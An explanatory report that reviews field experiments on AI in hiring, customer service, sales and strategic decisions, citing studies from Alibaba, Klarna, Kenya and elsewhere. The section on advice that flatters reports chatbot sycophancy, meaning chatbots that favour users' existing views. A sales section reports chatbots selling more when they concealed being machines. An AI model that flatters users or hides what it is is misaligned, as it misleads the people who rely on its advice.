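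The result with disclosure matters most to employers. They could hide their use of AI only until staff found out, and Avery and colleagues note that employers increasingly have to tell job applicants when AI evaluates them. The later experiments suggest that disclosure may do less harm in hiring, since telling applicants that AI would judge them put few off, and only 5% of AI interviews in the Philippines ended because the applicant refused to talk to a machine. These findings don't settle the question for staff, who may get the software's comments every week rather than facing it once.

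Performance reviews, in which a manager rates a person's work over a year, are harder to automate, but human ratings have known weaknesses. Avery and colleagues cite earlier research in which evaluators avoided extreme scores to seem fair or prevent complaints, and the resulting bunched ratings were only weakly related to objective performance. The human evaluators in their own study also bunched their scores. So many applicants shared the same high scores that the cut-off for the top tenth was the same as for the top quarter.

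The evaluators' scores also drifted over the day, and the score for an applicant's first answer closely predicted the scores for all the later ones. The AI's scores were steadier and more spread out. This doesn't show that AI would write better performance reviews, because the tool scored five short answers to standard questions. A yearly review has to cover work that software may not record, such as helping a colleague or preventing a problem, and if pay depends on the score, people will learn what raises it.

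### How well the people hired do their jobs

The best studies of AI interviews measure outcomes early in a person's time at a firm, or before it begins. Jabarian and Henkel recorded who was still employed after a month, in an industry where up to 60% of staff may leave within a year. Aka and colleagues recorded who passed another interview, so a candidate who merely interviews well would pass both. Avery and colleagues used changes to applicants' LinkedIn profiles, and the applicants who did well on that measure mostly did so at other firms. An employer might also wonder whether it wants someone who moves quickly to a new job.

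The most useful step beyond this is the finding that people hired after AI interviews in the Philippines were no less productive. The firm hired these workers in 2025, so the finding can't show how they will perform after several years. It is also limited evidence about jobs in which a good decision takes years to show, including most management jobs.

A call centre that hires thousands of people can test whether AI improves its hiring by randomly assigning applicants to an AI or a human interviewer, then comparing the work of those it hires a year or two later. A firm that hires two engineers a year has too few hires to judge the method this way, so it has to rely on experiments at larger employers. For skilled jobs, those experiments have so far followed candidates only as far as the final interview, not into the job.

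## Has AI improved the management of customers?

A firm learns how well it has treated its customers much sooner than how well it has hired. Customers buy, complain, cancel or rate a chat within days or weeks, and the firm's computers record it. Customer relationship management means using these records to decide which customers to approach, what to offer them and how to look after them. This is a common use of AI, since about half of the American firms that use AI use it in sales and marketing.

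Besides using AI to recommend prices, companies use it to manage customers in three ways. Predictive AI estimates which customers are about to leave or likely to buy. Generative assistants draft replies for service staff, who decide what to send. Chatbots and AI agents deal with customers directly. Field experiments show that AI can speed up service and raise sales, but they provide little evidence that it solves customers' problems more often.

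### Why predicting departure is the wrong target

Firms with subscribers often estimate each customer's chance of leaving and send an offer to those most at risk. Suppose the bakery chain sells a bread subscription and can send any subscriber an offer that costs it €5. Customer A will probably move to another city and has a 60% chance of leaving, with or without the offer. Customer B finds the bread a little expensive and has a 30% chance of leaving, which the offer cuts to 15%. If the chain uses a model that predicts who will leave, it sends the offer to A and wastes €5. If it uses a model that predicts the effect of the offer, it chooses B and, assuming a subscriber who stays is worth €100, gains €10 on average (15% of €100, less the €5 cost).

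Customer C, who buys bread for an office, is less likely to leave than A or B. The offer also changes C's chance of leaving by less than it changes B's, but C is worth three times as much.

| Customer | Chance of leaving without the offer | Chance with the offer | Value if the customer stays | Average gain from the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | €100 | −€5 |
| B | 30% | 15% | €100 | €10 |
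| C | 20% | 10% | €300 | €25 |

The chain needs to know how much the offer changes each customer's chance of leaving. More accurate predictions of departure would not help, because the prediction for A is already right. The chain's ordinary records can't show the offer's effect either, since each customer either got the offer or didn't. It has to send the offer to a random sample first, then compare similar customers who did and didn't get it. If 100 people like B get the offer and 100 don't, about 15 of the first group and 30 of the second will leave. With groups that small, the estimated effect could easily be six percentage points too high or too low, so the method suits firms with many customers.

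Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, tested this idea with two firms. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal letters, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit (American Marketing Association, 2023). Both chose the recipients at random. Ascarza then used machine learning on the customers' histories to predict who would respond, and calculated that targeting customers by response would have led to departure rates 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points lower than targeting them by risk. In some cases, contacting the customers most at risk made more of them leave, perhaps because the message reminded them of a subscription they had forgotten.

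*Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* goes further and ranks customers by the offer's effect on profit, as with customer C. In two more field experiments, campaigns using this approach were significantly more profitable than those using competing models. These are good results, but they come from a handful of firms, all using predictive AI. They suggest that the gain depends as much on the management routine of running a small randomised trial before each campaign as on the software. The same reasoning applies to predicting who will buy, since an advertisement shown to someone who would have bought anyway earns nothing.

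### An assistant that suggests replies

Most of the evidence on generative AI in customer service comes from studies of assistants that help staff. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by chat for a large American company that sells software to small businesses. The assistant used GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, further trained on the company's past chats, with extra weight on those of its best agents. It suggested replies and links to technical documents, which agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT.

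The company assigned the assistant at random only in a pilot with about 50 agents. Only two people could give the three-hour training and the budget was limited, so members of the same team got access at different times. This let the researchers compare agents who had the assistant with agents who didn't yet, but managers decided who went first and tended to choose stronger agents. Agents who eventually got access had been resolving 2.0 customer problems an hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. The estimated gain is 24% after adjusting only for month and location, and 15%, or 0.3 more problems resolved per hour, after also adjusting for differences between individual agents and for their experience.

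Agents handled more chats at once, and the average chat, which had taken 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter. The share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance, and customer satisfaction did not change.

The gains differed greatly between novices and experts. The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more per hour than before and did slightly worse on customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved. Agents in their first month gained most, and those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. Newcomers who had the assistant from the start were resolving 2.5 problems an hour within two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

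Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passes on the habits of the best agents, who gain little because they already work that way. During outages, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This gain persisted among agents who had followed its suggestions closely, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Outages were rare, so the estimates are rough, but they suggest that people learned from the assistant. Before it arrived, managers trained agents in a short weekly session, reviewing a few chats and often just pointing out a weak performance figure. The assistant therefore took on some of the supervisors' coaching and provided it during every chat.

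### The same idea at Alibaba

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assistant on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. For four weeks from January 23, 2024, Alibaba gave it to 2,895 agents chosen at random from 5,940 who dealt with returns, refunds and delivery problems, all with less than a year in the job. The assistant, built on Alibaba's Qwen language models, suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, and the agents decided whether to use them.

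Agents with access identified the problem 7.9% faster, but the whole chat was only 1.1% shorter, about five seconds out of nearly eight minutes. Average ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale, and the share of customers giving one or two points fell from 35% by 1.2 percentage points. The share who came back with the same problem within three days stayed at about 38%.

These figures show the effect of having the assistant, but agents used its suggestions in only 22% of chats, and 18% of agents never used it. The researchers also estimated the effect of using it. On days when an agent received at least one rating, access raised the share of all that day's chats in which the agent used a suggestion by about 23 percentage points. Dividing the 0.042 gain in ratings by 0.228 gives an estimated gain of 0.18 if agents went from never using the assistant to always using it. On the same basis,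 chats would be about 4% shorter. The calculation assumes that access has no effect unless agents use the assistant, and agents who never used it showed no effect. The estimates apply only to agents who choose to use such a tool when they get it.

Even full use of the assistant wouldn't have reduced repeat contacts, because it didn't change Alibaba's rules on what agents may do for customers. If a bakery chain never refunds cakes that customers collect late, an assistant can help staff explain the rule quickly and politely, but a customer without a refund may well write again.

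The assistant had its largest estimated effects at the two ends of the skill range, raising ratings by 0.81 points for the agents with the lowest previous ratings and lowering them by 0.28 for those with the highest. The size of both effects is doubtful. The low-rated agents who got the assistant improved by 0.80 points in total, so the estimate can be right only if similar agents without it hardly improved. But the researchers sorted agents by their ratings over the previous four weeks and, as with Zara's least compliant managers, some low scorers should have improved anyway, so part of the narrowing gap is probably due to chance.

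Other evidence also suggests that the best agents did worse. When they used the assistant, they replied about 9% more slowly, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. They also spent longer in other customers' chats before returning to a waiting customer, though the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers suggest that the assistant led these agents to switch between chats more often, which made service worse for the customers left waiting.

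| | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main period | 2020–21 | Early 2024 |
| Customers | Small businesses with technical questions | Online shoppers with returns and refunds |
| Typical chat | About 40 minutes | About 8 minutes |
| Who got the assistant | Agents chosen by managers, in stages | Agents chosen at random |
| Length of chat | −8.5% | −1.1% |
| Problems solved | No clear change | No change in repeat contacts |
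| Customer satisfaction | No change | Slightly higher |
| Weakest fifth of agents | 36% more problems resolved per hour | Ratings up by 0.81 points |
| Strongest fifth of agents | No more resolved, slightly lower quality | Ratings down by 0.28 points, more repeat contacts |

Across the studies, weaker agents benefit most, the strongest may do worse, and the assistant barely affects how many problems get solved. But Alibaba's assistant saved much less time despite coming three years later, so the kind of work probably mattered more than the age of the model. Diagnosing a software fault takes up most of a 40-minute chat, which leaves a lot of time to save, whereas Alibaba's agents needed only about 35 seconds to identify a problem and already had a library of standard replies.

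*The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a third experiment, which ran for a year with 138 agents and more than 250,000 chats. Suggestions from an AI assistant made replies faster and customers more positive, but they worked poorly when the agent had to make up for an earlier service failure.

The best agents followed more of the assistant's suggestions over time, even though these slightly lowered the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the assistant learns from those same agents, so if they stop writing their own replies, later versions will have fewer good examples to learn from. They found no decline during their study.

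### When AI handles the chat

In August 2024 Alibaba tried an AI agent that talks to customers itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 17-day experiment with 647 randomly assigned service workers. The AI agent handled only standard problems, about 6% of all chats, while a worker watched and could take over. Software monitored the chats and handed them to the worker if the AI got stuck or the customer became annoyed. Workers in the comparison group handled every chat themselves.

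For the standard problems, chats were 16.8% shorter and customers came back about as often, but ratings fell by 0.41 points out of five. What happened depended on how the chat ended:

| How the chat ended | Share of the AI's chats | Length | Rating | Repeat contact within a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished it alone | 35% | −65% | −0.86 | No clear change |
| Software handed over a problem the AI couldn't solve | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
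| The worker took over unprompted | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points, possibly chance |
| Software handed over an annoyed customer | 9% | +41% | −0.93 | +6 points |

The changes are relative to similar chats that people handled from start to finish. The researchers could match customers on their history and problem but not on their temper. The last row probably overstates the harm, because some customers who became annoyed with the AI would have become annoyed with a person too.

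The first row is the most surprising. Customers whose chats the AI finished alone were no more likely to come back than those who dealt with a person, yet they rated the service much lower. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to the AI's style of communication. A firm would therefore judge the AI a success or a failure depending on whether it looked only at solved problems or only at ratings.

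Workers were also worse at rescuing a chat once the customer was annoyed. They replied more slowly, wrote less and proposed fewer solutions than when the AI had simply met a problem it couldn't solve. The researchers think workers gave up on customers they saw as lost, and recommend that they step in earlier. Pay may also have mattered, because Alibaba paid for these chats only by number, while pay for other chats also depended on quality. Workers therefore had little financial reason to spend longer on an angry customer.

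The chats that workers still handled themselves became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers switched away from them less often. Across all chats, service was 3.2% faster with no clear change in quality. A firm could instead appoint specialists to supervise the AI. They might spot trouble sooner, but the firm would lose the gains in the other chats, and the specialists would spend their days with frustrated customers. The experiment didn't compare the two arrangements.

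The AI agent finished only about 2% of all chats without help, so the experiment can't show what happens when AI takes over most of a firm's customer service. AI agents have improved a great deal since August 2024, so a newer one would probably need help less often.

### Selling, and admitting to being a machine

Customers may buy less from a chatbot when they know it is one. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong, Fang and Qu randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a person. The calls followed a tight script, so the chatbot needed much less skill than today's systems have. When it didn't disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%, which would put its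 sales at roughly the level of the inexperienced staff.

A later experiment found that disclosure had a much smaller effect. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) worked with a platform that offers delivery jobs to truck drivers. Its voice chatbot called 11,000 drivers, and disclosing that it was a machine lowered the chance of a response by about 11%. Adding filler words and interjections to make it sound more human raised the chance of a response by 5.6% and drivers' intention to accept a job by 10.1%. These changes still helped when the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine.

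This experiment differed from the 2019 test because a driver who answers the phone may earn money from the call, while a bank customer is being asked to spend it. Responding is also a much smaller step than buying. Both experiments used chatbots that predate the generative models many people now talk to every day. Disclosure probably still reduces sales, but the 80% figure is a poor guide to how much.

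Written sales chats have produced clearer gains, especially where the alternative is no service. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports experiments in online retail where shoppers could ask about a product before buying. Sales were 16.3% higher with a generative chatbot than with an automatic message that nobody was available. The share of shoppers who bought rose by 21.7%, which implies slightly smaller orders on average. Much of this gain comes from answering shoppers at all, so a shop with enough sales staff would already have that part.

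AI can also help human sellers by handling customers' first questions and passing on those it can't answer. In the same research, this combination raised sales by 11.5% compared with human staff alone, which is a more demanding comparison. The result suggests that dividing work between AI and people can work better than using people alone in sales as well as in service.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports the newest and a much larger test, covering 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites between May and September 2026. Tannenbaum's company makes Javo, one of the two sales agents tested. The sites randomly offered visitors no agent, Javo, or an agent using a leading general-purpose model with the same tools. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with no agent, with a plausible range of 5–15%.

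Among visitors who chatted, the share who bought something was 21.6% higher with Javo than with the general-purpose agent. This comparison is less reliable because the two agents may have drawn different kinds of visitors into a chat. On 20 sites with human sales staff, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with Javo bought something, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with staff, and each Javo conversation cost 1.8% as much as one with staff. For a firm considering such an agent, the lower cost matters far more than the tiny difference in sales. The test covered websites but not phone calls, where customers may be less patient with a machine.

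### What happened at Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is the best-known case of a firm replacing service staff with AI. It had about 5,000 employees in 2023, when it became an early business customer of ChatGPT, according to Computer Weekly. Its customer service assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models, handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of Klarna's chats, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

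Accounts of the job cuts differ. Global Payroll Association's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025) says Klarna laid off staff and paused hiring in 2024 as it prepared to go public. Computer Weekly says employees left voluntarily and AI took on their work. By late 2025 the company had fewer than 3,000 employees.

Klarna said in its report for the first quarter of 2025 that consumer satisfaction had not dropped after it introduced the assistant. But customers complained of generic answers and of an assistant that couldn't handle complicated questions, according to Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester, quoted in Customer Experience Dive. In mid-2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that people would provide a premium service while AI answered the easy questions. The company began to test flexible staffing, recruiting its own customers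 as agents who would log in when demand rose.

Klarna's use of AI was growing, although many accounts describe the change as a retreat from it. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the assistant did the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million. Klarna seems to have given up on automating nearly everything while still using AI for most customer inquiries.

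Klarna's savings claim is hard to assess. It comes to about $70,000 per agent replaced, which depends on what Klarna assumes those agents would have cost. The number of agents is also an estimate, and if it is based on the number of chats, it rises whenever customers return because the first answer didn't help. *Klarna's AI Savings* (Wayt, 2024) reports that sales and marketing expenses also fell by 16% in the first nine months of 2024, but a firm can cut its advertising without AI.

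Klarna later said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with a person, but this comparison can mislead if the assistant gets easier questions. Suppose customers would rate human staff 4.6 out of five on easy questions and 3.8 on hard ones. If the AI takes the easy questions and is rated 3.8, it matches the staff who now handle the hard ones, even though its customers would have been much happier with a person.

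Klarna's case shows that a large firm can pass most of its customer chats to AI and keep doing so for well over a year, and that it may still want people for the difficult ones. It doesn't show how customers would have behaved without AI, or whether a typical firm would save money. Klarna was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it reason to present its use of AI favourably, and the press follows a famous reversal more closely than a quiet success. A firm in Klarna's position could measure the effect of AI better by sending a random share of its easy questions to people, then comparing those customers' ratings, repeat contacts and later purchases with those of customers served by AI.

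## Does AI improve strategic decisions?

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) defines strategic decisions as commitments of resources that shape a firm's long-term performance, such as entering a market or funding years of research. Klarna could test its assistant on millions of customer questions, but a firm deciding whether to enter a new market makes that decision only once and may wait years to learn whether it chose well.

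Of the firms using AI that Bonney and colleagues studied, 45% use AI in strategy and business development. People with investment experience rate business plans written by a language model slightly higher, on average, than plans by entrepreneurs applying to an accelerator. The scores that models give business plans broadly agree with investors' scores. The best models also predict much better than managers which ventures will raise the most money. There is much less evidence that managers who consult language models make better decisions.

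### Why strategy is hard to test

Suppose half of the bakery chain's big decisions work out, and an AI adviser would raise that to 60%, a large improvement. A researcher would need to see about 200 decisions to have a good chance of telling the improvement from luck, which would take 200 years if the chain makes one such decision a year. Alibaba's stock software makes far more than 200 decisions every time it runs.

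Researchers can study more decisions by pooling data from many firms, but each firm's situation is different. Results also depend on recessions, rivals and chance, and a firm that has sold its factories can't find out what would have happened if it had kept them. The essay *Can AI Do Strategy?*, which introduces a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure rather than where the reasoning is deepest.

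Researchers therefore test parts of the work separately, and use something they can measure soon in place of long-term success.

| Part of the decision | In the bakery chain | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Generating options | Listing ways to grow | Investors' ratings of plans |
| Evaluating them | Judging which plan is soundest | Agreement with expert judges |
| Forecasting | Predicting sales in a new city | Money a venture raises, or a share price a month later |
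| Choosing | Committing money to one plan | Small firms' profits over two months, or a score in a simulation |

### Business plans written by AI

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, used ten applications that a European accelerator, a programme that gives young firms money and mentoring, had already judged, accepting five and rejecting five. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, each entrepreneur's description of a problem and had it write the rest of the plan: the solution, the market and how to reach customers. They also used a language model to correct the spelling and grammar in the entrepreneurs' own plans, so that the AI versions wouldn't win just by having fewer mistakes.

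In February 2024, 250 people with investment experience each rated ten plans. For each one they saw either the entrepreneur's version or the AI's, at random and without a label. The AI's plans scored 0.14 standard deviations higher, enough to move a middling plan from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. Evaluators recommended 57% of the entrepreneurs' plans for the accelerator and about 62% of the AI's. Nearly all of the gain came from the weaker applications:

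| Effect of replacing the entrepreneur's plan with the AI's | Applications the accelerator had rejected | Applications it had accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score (standard deviations) | +0.29 | 0 |
| Recommended for the accelerator | +7 points | +3 points |
| Evaluator wanted an introduction | +8 points | −2 points |
| Stated likelihood of investing (0–100) | +5.9 | −0.8 |

The entrepreneurs had already found a problem worth solving, which may be the hardest part. The experiment covered only ten problems, and nobody invested money or ran the businesses. Evaluators rated the plans one at a time, so the experiment couldn't show whether the AI's plans would lose value if everyone used them. If every bakery chain in a city asks the same model how to grow and gets the advice to supply hotels, the idea is worth less to each of them. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim acknowledge the risk that language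 models reproduce conventional strategies.

In a later experiment described by Allen and McDonald, 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on new product ideas, some with GPT-4 and some without. Independent experts rated the solutions developed with AI 0.37 standard deviations higher.

Experts' ratings can be misleading, though. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, consultants who used GPT-4 on a problem designed to be too hard for it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it, yet evaluators rated their written recommendations higher in quality.

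### AI as a judge of plans

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim's second study used 138 plans from a start-up competition at a business school, each scored by three to five investors. GPT-3.5 scored the plans on the same ten criteria, such as the team and the market opportunity. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the investors' average, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. On a related measure, agreement was 0.51 between the AI and the investors' average, compared with 0.25 between individual investors.

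That comparison exaggerates the AI's advantage. An average of several judges contains less random error than one judge's score, so it is easier to agree with. If individual judges agree with each other at 0.25, one judge should agree with the average of four others at about 0.38. GPT-3.5 still exceeded that level, but by half the published margin.

The same correction applies to *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026). An AI judge's scores correlated at 0.72 with the average scores of 16 experts, while pairs of experts correlated at 0.16 on average. One expert should correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15, so the AI's advantage remains large. But the experts and the AI gave nearly everything high marks, which left little variation to compare.

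An AI can also agree with experts and be wrong. If it overrates a fashionable industry as investors do, it will match their judgments and repeat their mistakes.

### Why averaging many judgements changes the result

A single AI judgement of two business models can depend on the order in which they are presented. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had language models compare business models in pairs and pick the one more likely to succeed. AI wrote one set of 60, and another 60 came from a competition. The researchers also swapped the order within pairs, and Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making* reports the results. On the AI-written set, the most consistent model, GPT-4 Turbo, picked the same business model both times in 80.9% of pairs, while Claude 2 did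 so in as few as 42.2%. On the competition set, GPT-3.5 did so in as few as 29.9%. Choosing at random would give the same answer twice half the time, so the lowest figures mean that the models were often choosing by position.

Averaging a model's judgements removes much of this error. If the model judges every pair in both orders, each plan gets the advantage of position once, and the two effects cancel. Averaging also reduces random error. If a model picked the better of two plans 60% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority vote of 25 judgements would be right about 85% of the time.

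Doshi and colleagues combined judgements from AI models made by five companies, using different prompts and roles, such as founder or investor. The combined ranking had a correlation of about 0.67 with the human experts' ranking in both sets. Adding more judgements helped more than adding variety. The AI's top choice matched the experts' in only five of ten industries in the first set and four in the second. In the first set, non-experts matched the experts' top choice in two industries.

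Averaging can't correct an error that all the judgements share. If every model overrates plans that mention sustainability, the average of 25 votes will overrate them too. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may need less averaging.

### Predicting which ventures will raise money

A better test compares AI's predictions with actual outcomes. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for products that don't exist yet. The projects had started after the models' training data ended and were still collecting money, so no model could have seen the results. Over three days from October 31, 2025, 19 models and several groups of people predicted which projects would raise the most. They all used the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out the projects'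 names and the amounts raised so far.

Three investors with business school training each ranked all 30 projects, and 346 managers recruited online each compared three pairs.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |
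| Guessing | 0 | 50% |

The AI's lead over the managers is too large to be chance. Its lead over the best investor is less certain, since chance would produce a gap that large about six times in 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the best of 19 models, and a firm choosing a model beforehand wouldn't have known which would do best. Claude models, which do well on most general tests, ranked near the bottom of the AI forecasters. Still, most versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result doesn't depend on Gemini alone.

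Combining several models did not beat the best single model, and neither did combining models with people. Each model had already compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 judgements, so its ranking was an average with the effect of position removed. The result therefore need not contradict Doshi and colleagues.

The summaries gave everyone the same information, but they also ruled out things an investor would normally do, such as meeting the founders or trying the product. Raising money on Kickstarter is also different from making a profit. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde describe critics who think strategy depends on new theories about how a market could work, which a model trained on existing text can't supply. The Kickstarter test doesn't settle that dispute, because language models have probably read about many earlier campaigns, and the critics are concerned with decisions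 that have few precedents.

### Imitating a panel of finance chiefs

Some firms may use AI to simulate the opinions of people they can't easily consult. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officers of specific public companies on specific dates and rate their optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100. The model's ratings matched 6,075 real ones from a survey between 2002 and 2025 reasonably well, and more closely when it received more information, especially the same person's earlier answers.

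The imitations' answers varied too little, with an average spread in a given quarter of 75% of the real one. The figure was 90% for people whose earlier answers the model had, but only 26% for first-time respondents. A chief executive who asks a chatbot to play ten finance chiefs will therefore probably hear far less disagreement than from ten real ones.

This study tested whether AI can predict what executives think, not whether it can predict the economy. In February 2020, neither the real finance chiefs nor their AI imitations appeared to expect the pandemic slump that began weeks later. The researchers had told the model to ignore later events, and its failure to foresee the slump suggests that it followed this instruction.

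### Executives who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia

A model that forecasts well by itself may still be of little help to its user, who has to ask the right question and decide what to believe. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde cite an experiment in which using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about strategic problems without necessarily improving their predictions.

In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives the recent share price of the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to predict it a month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT and half discussed the share with colleagues, and everyone forecast again. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and their forecasts improved.

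The change in confidence is better evidence than the change in accuracy. Everyone was forecasting Nvidia's share price on the same day, so accuracy was in effect tested against only one outcome. If the shares had jumped that month, the optimists would have looked like the better forecasters, even if the conversations had been the same. To show that ChatGPT makes executives' forecasts worse in general, researchers would need to test forecasts for many companies' shares over many months.

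It is still plausible that ChatGPT affects executives' forecasts differently than colleagues do. In a discussion, an executive who expects a rise is likely to meet someone who expects a fall, and the disagreement is a reason for doubt. ChatGPT supplies information but not a rival forecast from someone who has seen the same chart. The experiment had no group that forecast twice without advice, so it can't show how much people would have changed their minds anyway. The article appeared in July 2025, so the participants used a version of ChatGPT that has since been replaced.

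### Advice that flatters

One explanation for overconfidence is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and praise their ideas. An executive who already favours a takeover might ask a chatbot about it, get mostly supporting reasons, and become more determined to go ahead.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each, drawn from 30 that are standard in economics experiments, including dividing money between investments and forecasting the stock market. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly gave them no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

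The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial view than against it. Yet people who initially leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected them to move further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened the effect, but its users still did not end up clearly further apart than people without a chatbot.

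This seems to be because a biased adviser can still be informative. If a manager who wants to open a second bakery hears eight arguments in favour and five against, some of the five may be new to the manager. Users can also discount the flattery, as they would with a salesperson. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than less frequent users did, which fits the idea that users learn to discount the flattery.

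In tasks with a correct answer, people with the ordinary chatbot were also more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. AI made people more confident in both this experiment and the Nvidia one, but accuracy improved only in this one. Conlon and Schwardmann's evidence on the average effect is stronger because they used many tasks and a group without AI.

Their chatbot was also about as sycophantic as the average of 102 other models from 17 companies, and there was no sign that newer models were more sycophantic. But the participants had just seen each problem and had little attachment to their first answer. An executive who has spent a year arguing for a takeover may be less willing to listen to the five arguments against it.

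### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

The best evidence on whether AI advice improves real business results comes from small firms, whose owners decide on products, prices and investment themselves. In a trial that ran from May to November 2023, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*) randomly gave half of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. The adviser had instructions to tailor its advice to Kenyan small businesses and give three to five suggestions for each question. The other half received written business guides, which hardly anyone used. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been running the business for a year. Nine in ten earned monthly profits of roughly $15 to $340.

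On average, the adviser made no clear difference to sales and profits over the next two months, with a plausible range from a small loss to a small gain. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the adviser lowered performance by nearly 10% for owners whose businesses had been in the weaker half, and may have raised it by over 15% for those in the stronger half.

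Sorting owners by past performance doesn't create this gap by itself, because the researchers compared weak owners who had the adviser with equally weak owners who did not, and any natural recovery would affect both groups. They also planned this comparison in advance, which reduces the risk that they searched many groups for a striking one. The estimate for each half is less certain than the finding that the halves differed.

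Strong and weak owners asked similar questions, received similar advice and were about equally likely to change something, but they differed in which advice they followed. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, and weaker owners were especially likely to act on generic ones, such as cutting prices or advertising more. If a shop buys a loaf for 80 cents and sells it for €1, a 10% price cut halves its profit per loaf, so it has to sell twice as many loaves to earn the same.

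Stronger owners chose suggestions that suited their business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a cybercafe owner who began renting out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who sold cold drinks to waiting customers. The researchers conclude that how useful this kind of advice is depends on the judgement of the person receiving it. That explanation fits, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of the messages and of what owners said they had changed. Weaker owners might also have lacked the money to carry out the better suggestions.

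In the call-centre studies, the weakest workers gained most. The Kenyan results probably differ because of the task. A support agent gets a suggested answer to a customer's question, whereas a business owner has to decide which problem matters and which of two dozen suggestions to follow. A large company's executives may also have staff who can check the advice, so the Kenyan results don't transfer directly to them.

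The trial tested a 2023 model whose only information about each business was what the owner typed. Newer models may give less generic advice, particularly if they are connected to a firm's accounts. The researchers suggest giving the AI more information about each business to make its advice more specific. Two months is long enough to see the effect of a price cut but too short to judge a new product line or a second shop.

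### AI as the general manager

AI can also make the decisions itself. Allen and McDonald tested 34 models on a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy. The player manages a battery company for up to eight years, setting prices, forecasting sales and dividing a limited research budget between two technologies. The old one brings in about 80% of revenue but will decline. The new one needs years of investment before it pays off, and a player who spends too much on it too soon runs out of money. Players who lose money three years running or badly miss their sales forecasts are fired.

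The researchers changed the names of the company and its technologies so that the models couldn't recall published solutions. They calculated a score that gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology, and compared the models' scores with those of 249 MBA students on their first attempts. GPT-3.5 and other early models did much worse than the students. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025, led by OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the students' average. But GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, all from the second half of 2025, fell below it.

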